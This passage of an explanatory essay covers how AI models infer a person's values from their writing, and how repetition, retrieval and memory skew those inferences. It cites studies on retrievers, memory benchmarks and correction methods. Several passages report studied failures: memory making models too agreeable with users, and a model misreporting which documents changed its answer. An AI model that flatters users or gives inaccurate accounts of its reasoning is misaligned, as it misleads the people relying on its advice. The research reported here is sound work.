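The same words can also mean different things to different readers. One participant said that he and a close friend showed affection by teasing each other. His benevolence score had risen over time, which he associated with their becoming more formal. "Our friendship would be better if we were less benevolent towards each other," he said. Another participant objected to a low universalism score in his chats with his mother because the model had misread a joke as literal.

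Some important relationships produced little text. One participant texted his friends but phoned his father about anything that mattered. In pilot sessions, several people admitted holding back conversations they found too sensitive, even after learning that the researchers would not keep the messages. Koo and colleagues note that the profiles may therefore underrepresent the relationships in which people express their values most strongly.

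Averaging the profiles is not a reliable way to find the person's real values, because averaging works for random errors and people adapt to their audiences in consistent ways. Koo and colleagues do not regard any of a person's profiles as more authentic than the others, and they warn against automatically treating what people express as a noisy measure of an underlying trait. One participant told them that he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested.

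Another participant thought instead that the values that varied between her relationships described how she treated people, while the ones that stayed the same described her. This seems better than averaging, since a value that someone voices to her boss, her parents and her friends is less likely to be a performance for any one of them. But some values, such as kindness, please almost every audience, so a person who is kind in every chat may be deeply kind or may have noticed that people like it.

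### When a signal is good evidence

People can want to impress an audience and still mean what they say. Tosi and Warmke accept that grandstanders may sincerely believe their claims. In economic games that Jordan, Rand and others reported in 2016, people who paid to punish a selfish player were trusted more, and they were in fact more trustworthy. Their punishment was a fairly accurate signal of trustworthiness, partly because it cost them money.

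Even propaganda can be informative when a false claim would hurt the propagandist. During the Second World War, British analysts concluded that Germany was preparing a new weapon, partly because Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, kept promising one to the German public. They reasoned that Goebbels would not raise hopes he expected to disappoint. The first flying bombs hit London in June 1944.

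The same reasoning applies to personal messages. Suppose a learner starts out thinking a man is equally likely to give honesty a high or a low weight. If 90% of people who give it a high weight would share a post praising whistleblowers, and 80% of people who give it a low weight would too, then seeing him share one raises the probability of a high weight only from 50% to 53%. If 40% of the high-weight group would report their own manager for fraud, but only 5% of the low-weight group would, then a message showing that he had done so raises the probability from 50% to 89%.

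Eighteen shared posts would provide as much evidence as that one message only if each post were independent of the others, and they probably wouldn't be. If he shared the first because his friends would approve, he has the same reason to share the next seventeen.

Saying in public that one holds a value takes little effort, but it can also be evidence that the speaker endorses the value, even if he gives it little weight. Suppose a father tells everyone that his family comes first, but works until nine most evenings. He is wrong about what currently moves him. But he could have boasted about his career instead, and he may have chosen his family because he wants to be the kind of man who would put them first. In that case, his talk is weak evidence of the weight he gives his family and much stronger evidence of what he endorses. His public remarks can't settle whether he wants to be that man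 or only wants others to think he is. If he privately asked his assistant to stop accepting meetings after five, and kept to it when a client complained, that would be much better evidence that he wants to be that man.

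## How a learner turns repetition into weight

Suppose the father who works until nine tells ten people over a year that his family comes first, and his assistant reads all ten messages. Suppose too that any one message, taken alone, would double the odds that he gives his family more weight than his career. If the odds start out even and the messages are independent, the assistant should double them ten times:

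2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1,

a probability of 99.9%. But if he wrote the sentence once for a Christmas letter and pasted it into nine more, the copies add nothing. The odds should then be 2 to 1, or 67%.

Statements are independent in this sense if, for someone with a given set of weights, making one statement doesn't change the chance of making the next. Most people's statements aren't, because people have stock phrases. After the first statement, each further one should multiply the odds by

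chance of repeating it if family weighs more / chance of repeating it if career weighs more.

A pasted copy multiplies the odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged. If the father is slightly more likely to keep repeating the statement when it is true, each repeat might multiply the odds by 1.05. All ten statements together would then justify odds of 2 × 1.05⁹, or about 3 to 1.

Treating copies as independent evidence can reverse a conclusion as well as exaggerate it. Suppose a man once turned down a promotion that would have taken his weekends, which favours family over career by 20 to 1. He also pasted the same line about living for his work into ten job applications, which together favour career by 2 to 1. The combined evidence favours family by 10 to 1. A learner that counted the ten applications separately would favour career by 1,024 to 20, or about 51 to 1.

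Personal archives are full of copies. Email programs often put earlier messages underneath each reply, so a sentence from the start of a long thread can appear a dozen times. Someone whose signature includes a request to consider the environment before printing repeats that value in every email, even when they are doing something that may conflict with it, such as booking a flight.

Repetition bias is a learner's tendency to give a statement more credit because it is repeated, even though the repeats add no new evidence. Training and retrieval can each produce a similar error, even if nobody programs the system to multiply odds.

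### Learning to write like someone

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and a mimetic model gets further training on one person's writing. Training penalises the model for giving a low probability to what the person actually wrote. As a simplification, treat the choice of which value to mention as a single prediction. The average penalty is then

−Σ f(k) × log q(k),

where f(k) is the share of the person's mentions that concern value k, and q(k) is the probability the model gives it. The penalty is smallest when q(k) = f(k) for every value, so training pushes the model towards the person's own rate of talk.

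The sales manager's mentions were 85% achievement, 13% environment and 2% honesty. A model that matched those shares would have a penalty of about 0.48, while one that followed her weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would have a penalty of about 1.54. That suits imitation, because her colleagues would be puzzled if half the emails the model drafted for her brought up honesty. But the same shares would be a poor basis for judging whether she would mislead a customer to earn a bonus.

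Real models do better than this simplification suggests because they predict words in context. A model could learn that she talks about targets in reviews and admits faults when customers ask about them. How often she talks about each overall would then matter less, because the model would respond to a question about a fault based on how she answers such questions.

Frequency still affects how well the model learns each context. In the worked example, honesty accounted for 200 of her 8,000 words about values. If training counts every word equally, a model could predict all 200 badly with little effect on its total penalty. On most occasions when honesty was at stake, she also didn't mention it, and the model can't tell from a reply like "the gearbox is fine" whether she was lying.

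### Which passages reach the model

An assistant with access to years of emails usually can't read them all for every request, so a retriever picks the passages that seem most relevant. A common kind of retriever turns the request and each passage into lists of numbers, scores how well each passage matches the request, and gives the assistant the few passages with the highest scores.

Suppose the nurse asks her assistant whether to take the better-paid job. Her archive has 30 relevant messages about money and 20 about Saturdays with her daughter, and the retriever sends five of them to the model. The money messages are nearly interchangeable complaints about rent, so their scores are nearly the same. If one of them outscores every message about her daughter, four more probably will too. The model then gets five messages about money and none about Saturdays, although money accounts for only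 60% of the relevant messages. If the retriever picked five at random, all five would be about money about 7% of the time.

Repetition within a passage can also raise the score a retriever gives it. In one test in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) gave several retrievers pairs of documents that both answered a question, such as where the politician James Paul Maher was born. One document named Maher in two more sentences, while the other had two more sentences that didn't name him. Over 250 such pairs, the retrievers tended to score the document that repeated the name higher.

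The retriever gave longer documents lower scores. If a retriever like this searched the writing of the man who complained briefly about money fifty times and wrote one 900-word letter to his sister, it could return five complaints and leave out the letter.

Fayyaz and colleagues found that repetition had less influence on search results than brevity, exact wording or the position of the answer in the document. The preference for exact wording is a problem for values that people show without naming. A search for "family" would favour "my family comes first" over "back by four", even if the second also showed that the writer valued family.

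The biases were much worse when combined. In another test, one document repeated the name from the question without containing the answer, and the other had the answer in the middle of unrelated sentences. Eight retrievers selected the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 8% of cases. Fayyaz and colleagues warn that enough documents of the first kind could fill the results. Newer assistants can search several times with different words, which might bring up the nurse's Saturdays, but only if something prompts a search for them.

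### What repeats do to a model's answer

Even if the retriever finds evidence on both sides, a model may favour whatever appears more often. Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested this on 13 openly available models in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026). They gave each model two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event, such as the person's nationality. The models generally favoured a table from a government agency over one from a social media user.

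The researchers then showed the social media user's table twice, under the same username. All 13 models now preferred the user's answer.

| What the researchers added | Average shift towards the user's answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A second copy of the table from the same user | 30 |
| A second copy of the table from a different user | 34 |
| A second user's name on the original table | 6 |

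A second copy of the text had five times the effect of a second independent source. The bias toward repeated text was even stronger when neither answer had a named source. An assistant's stored notes about a user may also lack a record of their origins, which would make it hard to tell two observations from one saved twice.

Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the effect but usually didn't restore their original preferences. However, further training removed most of the bias in one small model. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and they are older and mostly much smaller than the ones in current assistants.

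People usually rephrase a complaint when they repeat it, so a test with paraphrases is closer to personal writing than one with exact copies. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with paragraphs from the web on each side. On a sample of 200 questions, four models first answered without documents, then saw up to ten paragraphs that opposed their answer. These paragraphs were either from different web pages or a language model's paraphrases of a single page.

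| Model | Changed answer after different documents | Changed answer after paraphrases of one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

When different documents changed a model's answer, they took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 documents to do so, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. But as paragraphs accumulated, the paraphrases became more effective than the different documents. Writing quality may explain part of the difference, because a language model wrote the paraphrases, while about three-quarters of the web documents in the full collection offered only weak evidence. Even so, nine paraphrases should add almost nothing to the evidence in the page they came from.

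The effect weakened when the models started with one paragraph on each side. Llama 3.1 70B then responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, although some smaller models still did the opposite. A single message about the nurse's daughter might therefore do a lot to offset many complaints about rent, provided the retriever passes it on.

Asking the model to reason step by step made almost no difference. When Naphade asked Llama to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, it was right for only 26% of questions. So a user who asked an assistant which messages had influenced its advice might get a list that left out the most influential ones.

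### One person who sounds like several

People make a similar mistake when they judge what a group thinks. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues ran six experiments on this (*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, 2007). According to Scientific American, participants read records of a focus group and estimated how the group and the wider population felt. They thought an opinion was more popular if it came up several times, even if only one person had expressed it.

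*Loudest Voice = Majority Opinion*, an article about the research, reports that one person giving an opinion three times had 90% of the effect of three people giving it once each. Participants weren't confused about who had spoken. Science Update's *Opinion Repetition* (2007) adds that the effect was strongest among people who knew nothing about the group's preferences beforehand.

Weaver and colleagues attribute the effect to accessibility, meaning that a repeated opinion comes to mind more easily and people take this ease as a sign that many others share it. They found no evidence that participants consciously reasoned about what the repetition meant. Language models may go wrong for different reasons, since a model has the repeated text in its input and doesn't need to recall it. But the comparison suggests that having a person check an assistant's profile against the messages might not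 fix the error. A reader who has just gone through forty complaints about rent is likely to be convinced by a profile that puts money first.

### From facts to values

These experiments concern factual claims or the popularity of an opinion, not how a learner estimates what one person values. The difference matters because repeating a claim can be evidence of what the speaker cares about even when it adds no evidence that the claim is true. If a stranger tells you twice that a bridge opened in 1932, you may suspect that the stranger likes bridges, even though you learned nothing more about the bridge the second time.

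The right response to repetition is therefore harder to specify for values. In the experiment with tables, a model could ignore the second copy. A learner that ignored every repeat in a person's messages would also ignore ten years of voluntary argument about animal welfare. A learner needs to separate new occasions from copies and stock phrases, then decide how much each new occasion adds. Weaver's participants had a different problem, because they were judging how many people held a view, whereas an assistant's user is known to be one person.

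Yun and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they compared a model's guesses about 20 people's values with those people's questionnaire answers. They didn't vary how often participants mentioned anything, so the study can't isolate the effect of repetition. One result may reflect another kind of double counting. The questionnaire has three items for each value, partly so that each answer can be checked against the others. For 8 of the 19 values, the model's answers were more consistent across items than the participants' own. The model may have had a clear estimate of those values, but its answers would also look consistent if it based all three on the same remark.

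A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a person's messages, add paraphrases of the ones in which the person voices a particular value, and see whether this changes a learner's prediction of what the person would give up for that value. They could then compare this with the effect of adding messages from new occasions. No such experiment seems to have been published.

### Assistants with a memory

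An assistant has to remember a remark before it can give it too much weight. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and personal facts belonging to 50 invented users, and wrote three versions of the conversation that revealed each one. For a pollen allergy, the user in the first version might say outright that they get hay fever every spring. In the second, they might ask for help with an email that happens to mention sneezing and a choice to meet indoors. In the third, they never name the allergy but talk throughout about windy days, watery eyes and tablets.

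Claude 4.6 Sonnet could later recall 99.3% of what users had stated outright and 80.4% of what they had discussed without naming, but only 49.0% of what they had mentioned in passing. For GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, the figures were 83.7%, 11.3% and 9.1%. The experiment varied how directly users expressed something, but not how often. Still, even a strong model was much more likely to forget a passing remark than one at the centre of a conversation. An assistant might therefore remember every speech the father makes about his family and forget the message where he mentions leaving work early for a school play.

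Feng and colleagues also tested whether the systems acted on what they remembered when it should have affected an answer. Even the best did so only about two-thirds of the time, and the systems did especially badly with health.

AI assistants can also use memories where they aren't relevant. Venkatachary's list of known problems with Google's Personal Intelligence includes "tunnel vision", in which the model relies too heavily on something it has inferred. A user who likes coffee shops asks for an itinerary for Australia and gets one built around coffee shops. Another, who has a marathon coming up, asks what socks to buy and gets recommendations only for running socks.

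In these examples, the assistant may be right about how much the user likes coffee or running, but it applies the preference to a request where other things matter more. For the user, the result is much the same as if the assistant had overestimated the preference, because coffee has displaced the Great Barrier Reef. This doesn't take much repetition. Venkatachary says that one email about a user's job might make the model keep tailoring its answers to a software engineer, and the mistake about the brother's concert tickets came from a single receipt.

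*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) attributes such errors mainly to "attraction bias", a tendency of language models to reuse and extend whatever text is in their context. Any preference that the system retrieves then influences the answer, even if it is irrelevant to the question. In one example, a user who likes a lively home full of guests asks for help with a moody cat. A preference that comes up in many messages has more chances to be retrieved and to affect answers to unrelated questions.

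In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They wrote 1,700 test items based on long simulated conversations with 20 users, and compared six models with and without memory. Some items had nothing to do with the user's interests, such as a keen cook's question about the difference between two internet protocols. Others tested whether the model agreed with the user too readily or gave similar answers to different questions. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%.

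Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 out of 100 on the unrelated questions. It scored 78 with a simple retriever and 38 with a system that condenses conversations into organised memories. Hu and colleagues found that the more elaborate memory systems generally did worse than simple retrieval. All the systems tended to return memories even when none was relevant, and the models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention measures how strongly the model draws on each part of its input, but it doesn't always show what determined the answer.

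*PersistBench* (2026) also reports high failure rates, both for memories that affect answers about unrelated parts of the user's life and for memories that make models too agreeable. It concludes that instructions in the prompt aren't enough to prevent these failures, and suggests systems should consider whether a memory is relevant to the task before using it.

### The post about gun control

A learner can also give weight to a subject that the user has turned down. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with 16 pairs of comments from a forum for Hillary Clinton supporters, each pair labeled to show which comment the user preferred. In the first pair, the user preferred a short comment about a Supreme Court decision on American Samoa to a longer, emotional one about gun control.

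Qwen3-8B, a small language model, reasoned about the first eight pairs before writing a summary of the user's preferences. In its reasoning, it wrote that the user had rejected the comment on gun control and "might be less engaged with that particular topic". A few paragraphs later, its summary listed gun control among the issues on which the user favoured serious discussion.

The model then updated this summary using the other eight pairs, which dealt with other subjects. It began its reasoning by restating the old summary as an account of what the user liked, and by then it was no longer using the label on the original comment. The new summary still included gun control.

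A system can also count one remark many times by rereading its own summary of it. Suppose the remark justifies odds of 2 to 1, and at each update the system treats the summary as if the user had just repeated the remark. After nine updates the odds reach 1,024 to 1, although the user has said nothing more on the subject.

The user's choice doesn't show indifference to gun control either. Liu and colleagues suggest that this user disliked long, emotional lectures. Someone who campaigned for gun control every weekend might dislike them too, so we can infer very little from the choice about the user's view of the issue. Liu and colleagues also picked this case to illustrate their own model's advantages, and a single case can't show whether the comment's length contributed to the error.

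A simpler learner that ignores which side a writer takes would make the same mistake, because it would record a rejection as another mention. A correction can have the same effect. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who tells Gemini, "I don't usually eat steak," and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Google doesn't explain the cause, but the correction adds one more message about steak to the user's history.

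### When the assistant keeps raising a subject

An assistant can also cause the user to repeat herself. Suppose the sales manager's assistant greets her each morning with her sales figures. She replies about her sales, and the assistant adds each reply to the record it uses to infer her interests.

Let b be the share of a topic in what she would write unprompted, m the fraction of her messages that reply to something the assistant raised, and a the share of the assistant's prompts that concern the topic. If her replies stay on the subject, the topic's share of all her messages is

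s = (1 − m) × b + m × a.

If the assistant raises each topic in proportion to its share of her messages, then a = s, and the equation gives s = b, the share she would have written anyway. If it always raises her leading topic, then a = 1, and a topic that makes up 40% of her unprompted writing would grow to 55% of her messages if a quarter of them were replies to the assistant. So an assistant inflates a topic in the long run only if it raises the topic more often than in proportion to its share of her messages. A retriever could easily cause this if it fills all five results with a topic that makes up 60% of the relevant messages.

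There is good evidence that memory makes assistants concentrate on fewer things. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 preferences from real chatbot conversations and placed each conversation in a longer history. They then asked an open question in the same general category as the preference but in a different setting, so that many answers would be reasonable. Six models, including GPT-6 Sol, answered each question ten times with each of five memory systems.

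With memory, all ten answers were essentially the same for about 34% of questions, compared with 6% when the models had no information about the user. Entropy, a measure of how varied the answers were, fell by 34% on average. Entropy barely changed when the models instead read the entire history, including any conversations in which the preference never came up, so the loss of variety seems to come largely from selecting and condensing what the user has said.

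Users want some narrowing from a personal assistant. Tan and colleagues are more concerned about cases like a user who has complained about immigration, asks for local news, and keeps getting negative stories about foreigners. If the user replies to those stories, the record will contain more about immigration. But the experiment measured the assistant's answers, so it doesn't show whether people then mention a topic more.

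A similar loop in training shows how a small lead can grow. Some developers have a model write pairs of answers, use an automatic scorer to pick the better one, train the model on the results, and repeat. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tracked features such as clarity and tone across several rounds. With standard methods, the mix of features moved further from the original each round, as the model produced more of what the scorer already rated highly. The study concerns models trained on many people's preferences, though, and a user can change the subject, which an automatic scorer can't.

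Talking with an assistant can at least change what people say they value. In the experiments in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people talked with a language model for up to ten minutes. Their reported priorities then moved towards values with a personal focus, such as achievement and self-direction, by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than those of people who received AI material without a conversation. The model's instructions named no values and left the recommendation to the participant. The shift was temporary and appeared with all three systems tested.

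That is a problem for any learner that asks about values by chatting, because the chat may affect the answers. The experiment is only indirect evidence for the loop, since its conversations were short and the assistant wasn't set up to return to one topic. To test the loop itself, researchers could randomly assign people to assistants that do or don't keep raising a subject, and count how often those people bring it up unprompted over several months. If the manager asked her assistant to stop sending sales figures, her request should count as evidence against a strong interest in them, but a program that only counted mentions would add one to the total for achievement.

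## Ways to correct for frequency, and what each assumes

Corrections for frequency differ in how much a system must assume about the person who wrote the text. Deleting duplicate text requires very few assumptions, but working out why someone raised a subject requires a theory of what they were trying to do.

### Counting occasions instead of words

A learner can first remove quoted replies, email signatures and pasted paragraphs. It can then group statements that have a common cause, such as five messages about one dispute with a customer, and give each group roughly the influence of one statement.

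To put a number on this, treat each statement as a noisy measurement of how much the person cares about something, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two statements. The average of n statements is then as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. This is the effective number of statements.

| Correlation r | Ten statements count as | A hundred count as |
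|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The father told ten people that his family comes first. If each message alone would double the odds and r is 0.8, the ten together justify odds of about 2.3 to 1 (a probability of 70%) instead of 1,024 to 1.

The formula is an approximation because it assumes that every pair of statements is equally correlated and every statement equally informative, whereas a real archive contains tight clusters and scattered remarks. The correlation, r, is also hard to estimate, because measuring the errors requires knowing how much the father really cares. A learner has to assume a value for r or estimate it from people whose sacrifices it knows about.

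How evidence is grouped into records can greatly change the weight a language model gives it. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small models evidence on disputed questions. When they split 160 words from one source into four records, the models' support for that side rose by 10 to 33 percentage points, although the words and their order stayed the same. When they merged four separate sources into one record, support fell by 9 to 32 points. Part of this came from the headings and labels around each record, and with those held constant, the effects were about 1 to 13 points.

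One remedy is to group passages before the model reads them, delete exact copies within each group, and present the rest as one record. A second message about the same dispute can still add a new detail. In experiments, adding more passages from the same source to a single record raised its influence by 3 to 30 points.

But someone has to supply the groups, and Liu and colleagues prove that text alone cannot always reveal them, since the same words can come from one source or from two. "Family comes first", written in March and again in October, could be a stock phrase or the father's explanation of two separate decisions. In another test, four texts in different styles restated one advertising brief. Programs that looked for shared wording missed all of these groups, while one that compared meanings found them all, although the researchers had built the texts from regular templates. One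 of the four models also gave the brief less support when it appeared as four records, the opposite of the expected effect.

Developers can instead train the model to resist repetition. Schuster and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 4B, a small model. Like the others they tested, it favoured a claim when the table it came from appeared twice. They kept the original model unchanged and trained a copy to give the same answers when a table was repeated as the original gave when the table appeared once. A smaller part of the training penalised the copy for changing its answers where nothing was repeated.

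When an unsourced claim conflicted with a government source, this training and an instruction to consider credibility together cut the effect of repeating the claim by 79%, from 46 points to under 10. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. It had trained only on claims from newspapers and private individuals, so what it learned carried over to new kinds of source.

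The training used invented facts and included no questions about people's preferences. Schuster and colleagues also warn against deleting duplicates in real systems without considering who wrote them. For values, it also matters when each statement was written. A model that had learned to ignore similar sentences might ignore a woman who told her employer five years in a row that she would not move abroad.

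### Recording silence as missing data

Grouping limits how much weight a subject gains from being discussed often, but it doesn't help with a value that never comes up. Koo and colleagues address this in Value Faces by letting the model answer "no data". On the system's scale of 1 to 5, a 1 means that the person showed the opposite of the value, not that they didn't mention it. In pilot tests without the "no data" option, models gave artificially low ratings to values that people had not discussed.

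Suppose two of a man's twenty conversations show strong concern for tradition, and a model rates each of them 5. The remaining eighteen are about other things. If the model rates those 1, his average is (2 × 5 + 18 × 1) / 20 = 1.4, and he looks like an opponent of tradition. If it leaves them out, his average is 5.

The actual score is a weighted mean:

score for value k = Σ w(i,k) × s(i,k) / Σ w(i,k),

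where s(i,k) is the rating for value k in conversation i, and the sums include only conversations with a rating. The weight is

w(i,k) = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight(i)) × confidence(i,k).

Insight is the model's estimate of how much the conversation reveals about the person's values in general, and confidence is how clearly the conversation shows the particular value in question. Both run from 0 to 1 here. At equal confidence, the most revealing conversation counts five times as much as the least revealing one. Koo and colleagues chose this ratio because pilot participants recognised themselves better in the resulting profiles.

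If the first conversation about tradition has an insight of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8, its weight is about 0.74. A passing remark with an insight of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.4 gets about 0.14. If the ratings are 5 and 2, the score is 4.5. The system also reports a margin of error. To calculate it, the system treats conversations with unequal weights as a smaller number of equally weighted ones, here about 1.4 instead of 2. This adjustment doesn't account for two conversations that grew out of the same quarrel, so a designer would still need to group them.

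With this rule, a model would have left national stability blank instead of giving it a 2 for P6, the doctoral student who wanted it but never discussed it. A blank better reflects the lack of evidence, but an assistant that has to choose for him still needs a number. It could use the average for people like him, or ask him.

Leaving silences out assumes that the conversations in which a value came up resemble those in which it didn't. That assumption fails when people save important subjects for phone calls, as some of the study's participants did, or keep quiet about a faith that could get them arrested. Leaving silences out can also discard evidence. If a man spends six months planning a wedding with his family and never mentions the church, the learner should probably lower its estimate of how much religion matters to him.

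### Adjusting for opportunity

Designers of recommender systems have a related problem. People mostly rate films they chose to watch, so the ratings overrepresent films they expected to like. A common correction is inverse-propensity weighting, which *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied to recommenders. The propensity p(i) is the chance that the system would observe rating i, and the method divides each observed item by that chance:

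corrected total = Σ x(i) / p(i).

*Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) explains that the correction is right on average if the propensities, meaning each item's chance of being seen, are right. An item with a 1 in 20 chance of being seen counts as 20 when it appears, which makes up for the 19 times in 20 when it doesn't.

The method would only recover the number of opportunities if a learner applied it to bare mentions, so the learner has to apply it to something more informative, such as what the person did on each occasion. Suppose a consultant can either finish some work or go home on each of 100 evenings a year. On 80 ordinary evenings she stays, and half the time she messages someone about it. On the other 20 a child is ill and she goes home, but she usually phones, so the chance of a message is only 1 in 20.

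A learner can expect about 40 messages about staying and one about going home, which suggests that she puts family first about 2% of the time. The correction counts each message about staying as 2 and each message about going home as 20. On average this gives the true figures of 80 and 20, but in any single year the estimate for going home could be far off.

| Messages about going home | Chance | Estimated evenings at home |
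|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 20 |
| 2 | 19% | 40 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 60 or more |

For N occasions that each have a chance p of producing a message, the standard deviation of the estimate is

√(N × (1 − p) / p).

The error is about 9 for the 80 evenings at work and 19 for the 20 evenings at home, so the second error is almost as large as the quantity being estimated. Designers can cap the weights to make the estimates vary less. But if no message can have a weight above 10, the average estimate for going home drops from 20 evenings to 10, and the learner again undervalues what she seldom writes about.

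*Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023), a survey, lists high variance and the need for accurate propensities as the method's main weaknesses. An earlier survey, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), describes how to obtain propensities as an open problem outside simple cases. If the learner assumed that the consultant writes about going home 1 time in 10, it would halve its estimate. For a value she never voices, p is zero, so weighting cannot correct for her silence.

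One approach in the 2023 survey uses a small unbiased sample to estimate the propensities. A personal assistant could ask the consultant at random moments over a month what she has just decided and why, then check how many of those decisions appear in her messages. Her answers would also show whether she treats an ill child and an ordinary dinner as the same kind of conflict, which the estimate of 20 evenings in 100 does not.

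### Modelling why the person spoke

People choose their words for a purpose, and a learner that models the purpose can learn more from a single remark. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built such a model for flight booking. When a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is also the most expensive, a learner that looked only at the booking might infer a taste for expensive flights. But the customer named the airline when they could have said "the expensive one", which suggests a preference for JetBlue.

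The model assumes that a speaker has two aims, to get the right flight now and to tell the assistant something useful for later:

P(remark | preferences) = α × P(remark, to get this flight) + (1 − α) × P(remark, to describe the preferences).

The number α measures how short-sighted the speaker is. The learner then infers the speaker's preferences from the remark, favouring those that would have made it likely.

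Suppose the customer is equally likely to care about the airline or to like expensive flights. If she wants only to identify the flight, either phrase would do, so she says "JetBlue" with probability 0.5 whichever preference she has. If she wants to describe her preference, she says it with probability 0.9 if she cares about the airline and 0.1 if she likes expensive flights. When α is 0.5, the overall probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, so hearing "JetBlue" raises the probability that she cares about the airline from 50% to 70%. When α is 1, her wording adds nothing to what her choice of flight already showed.

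To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired online workers and gave one worker in each pair hidden preferences about eight features of flights, such as price and number of stops. The workers played 813 games and made 2,568 remarks. The model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated language only as a description of the desired action.

The players had no reputations to protect and no old habits of speech, and the evaluation used the 91 games in which pairs had communicated best. The speaker model also treats remarks as independent once the preferences are known, so it can correct for the purpose of each remark and still overcount repeated ones. If the customer said "the JetBlue one" ten times out of habit, the odds in the example would reach about 4,800 to 1.

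*How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) distinguishes instructions, such as "book the train", from descriptions, such as "I hate flying". An instruction is enough if the assistant will do only that task, but a description becomes more useful the more the assistant has to decide alone. By this reasoning, people who closely supervise their assistants may give thousands of instructions and hardly ever say what they care about.

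Current assistants can attempt something similar in words. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a user's history and latest request, then write short records for a second model, which answers the request. Each record gives a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations in which it applies, and whether it is still current. An order of oat milk for one delivery can stay in memory without being recorded as a lasting preference. The system doesn't calculate probabilities as the flight model does.

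On 5,000 questions that depended on users' preferences, an agent with these records chose the right answer 53.7% of the time, compared with 48.9% with the best competing compact memory and 56.9% with the full history. The records were about one-sixtieth as long as the history, so some loss of evidence is unsurprising. When the agent had to write its own answers, a judging model scored those based on the records above those based on the full history.

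Lu and colleagues also tested whether the agents used the records properly. In ten cases a user had asked the assistant to forget a preference, and all ten requests were in the records. But one agent answered correctly in only one case, and another in only two. The manager could face the same problem after asking for no more sales figures, even if her assistant recorded the request.

In ten other cases, of which the two agents got zero and one right, it is hard to say what the right inference would be. In one, a user says they have got into jasmine tea, then buys some for their sister's birthday, and later asks what to buy for themselves. The answer key counted jasmine tea as a mistake. But the user had already expressed an interest in the tea, as Lu and colleagues point out, and buying it for a sister is no reason to disregard that.

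### Asking about trade-offs and letting people edit the answer

An assistant can also ask the nurse who keeps her Saturdays with her daughter whether she would give them up for £8,000 a year, then £12,000, then £10,000. If the lowest amount she would accept is between nothing and £16,000, four such questions narrow it to a range of £1,000. Putting ten values on one scale takes nine exchange rates, or 36 questions at this precision. That is fewer than the 57 in the long values questionnaire, and each one is about giving something up.

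Most people would still get tired of it, so in *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) infer preferences from a few choices and let the person correct the inferences. A language model first writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses those reasons into ten named dimensions, such as "tradition adherence" for moral dilemmas or "emotional depth" for films. After each choice, the system shows the person what it would conclude from that choice on three of these dimensions.

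In a test of this, 450 people each made 20 choices between two options in moral dilemmas, and 449 did the same for films. One group only chose, a second could also confirm or remove each inference, and a third could also change it on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". Using the named dimensions instead of ten random ones improved predictions of held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The table shows how much people's edits added to that.

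| Kind of edit | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The small loss for films could have been due to chance. Yet people in that group clearly preferred the summary that included their edits, by a wider margin than people whose edits had improved predictions about dilemmas. People like a profile they helped to write, so their approval is weak evidence that it is accurate.

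The edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, so a new assistant could gain a lot from asking early. But the participants gave nothing up when they said which film they would rather watch or which action was "more ethical or understandable". A person can think it more ethical to report a friend's fraud and still be unwilling to do it. The study also started from choices, so it doesn't show how well people would correct a profile drawn from ten years of their own messages.

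### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Choices, answers and edits are all behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone never determines what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function, which represents the person's preferences, and a planner, which turns those preferences into actions and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function can produce any behaviour, given the right planner.

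Suppose a man always orders fish. He may want fish and be good at getting what he wants. He may hate fish and always do the opposite of what he wants. Or he may have no preferences and order fish by reflex. All three explanations fit every order he has made or will make, so more observations can't tell us which is right.

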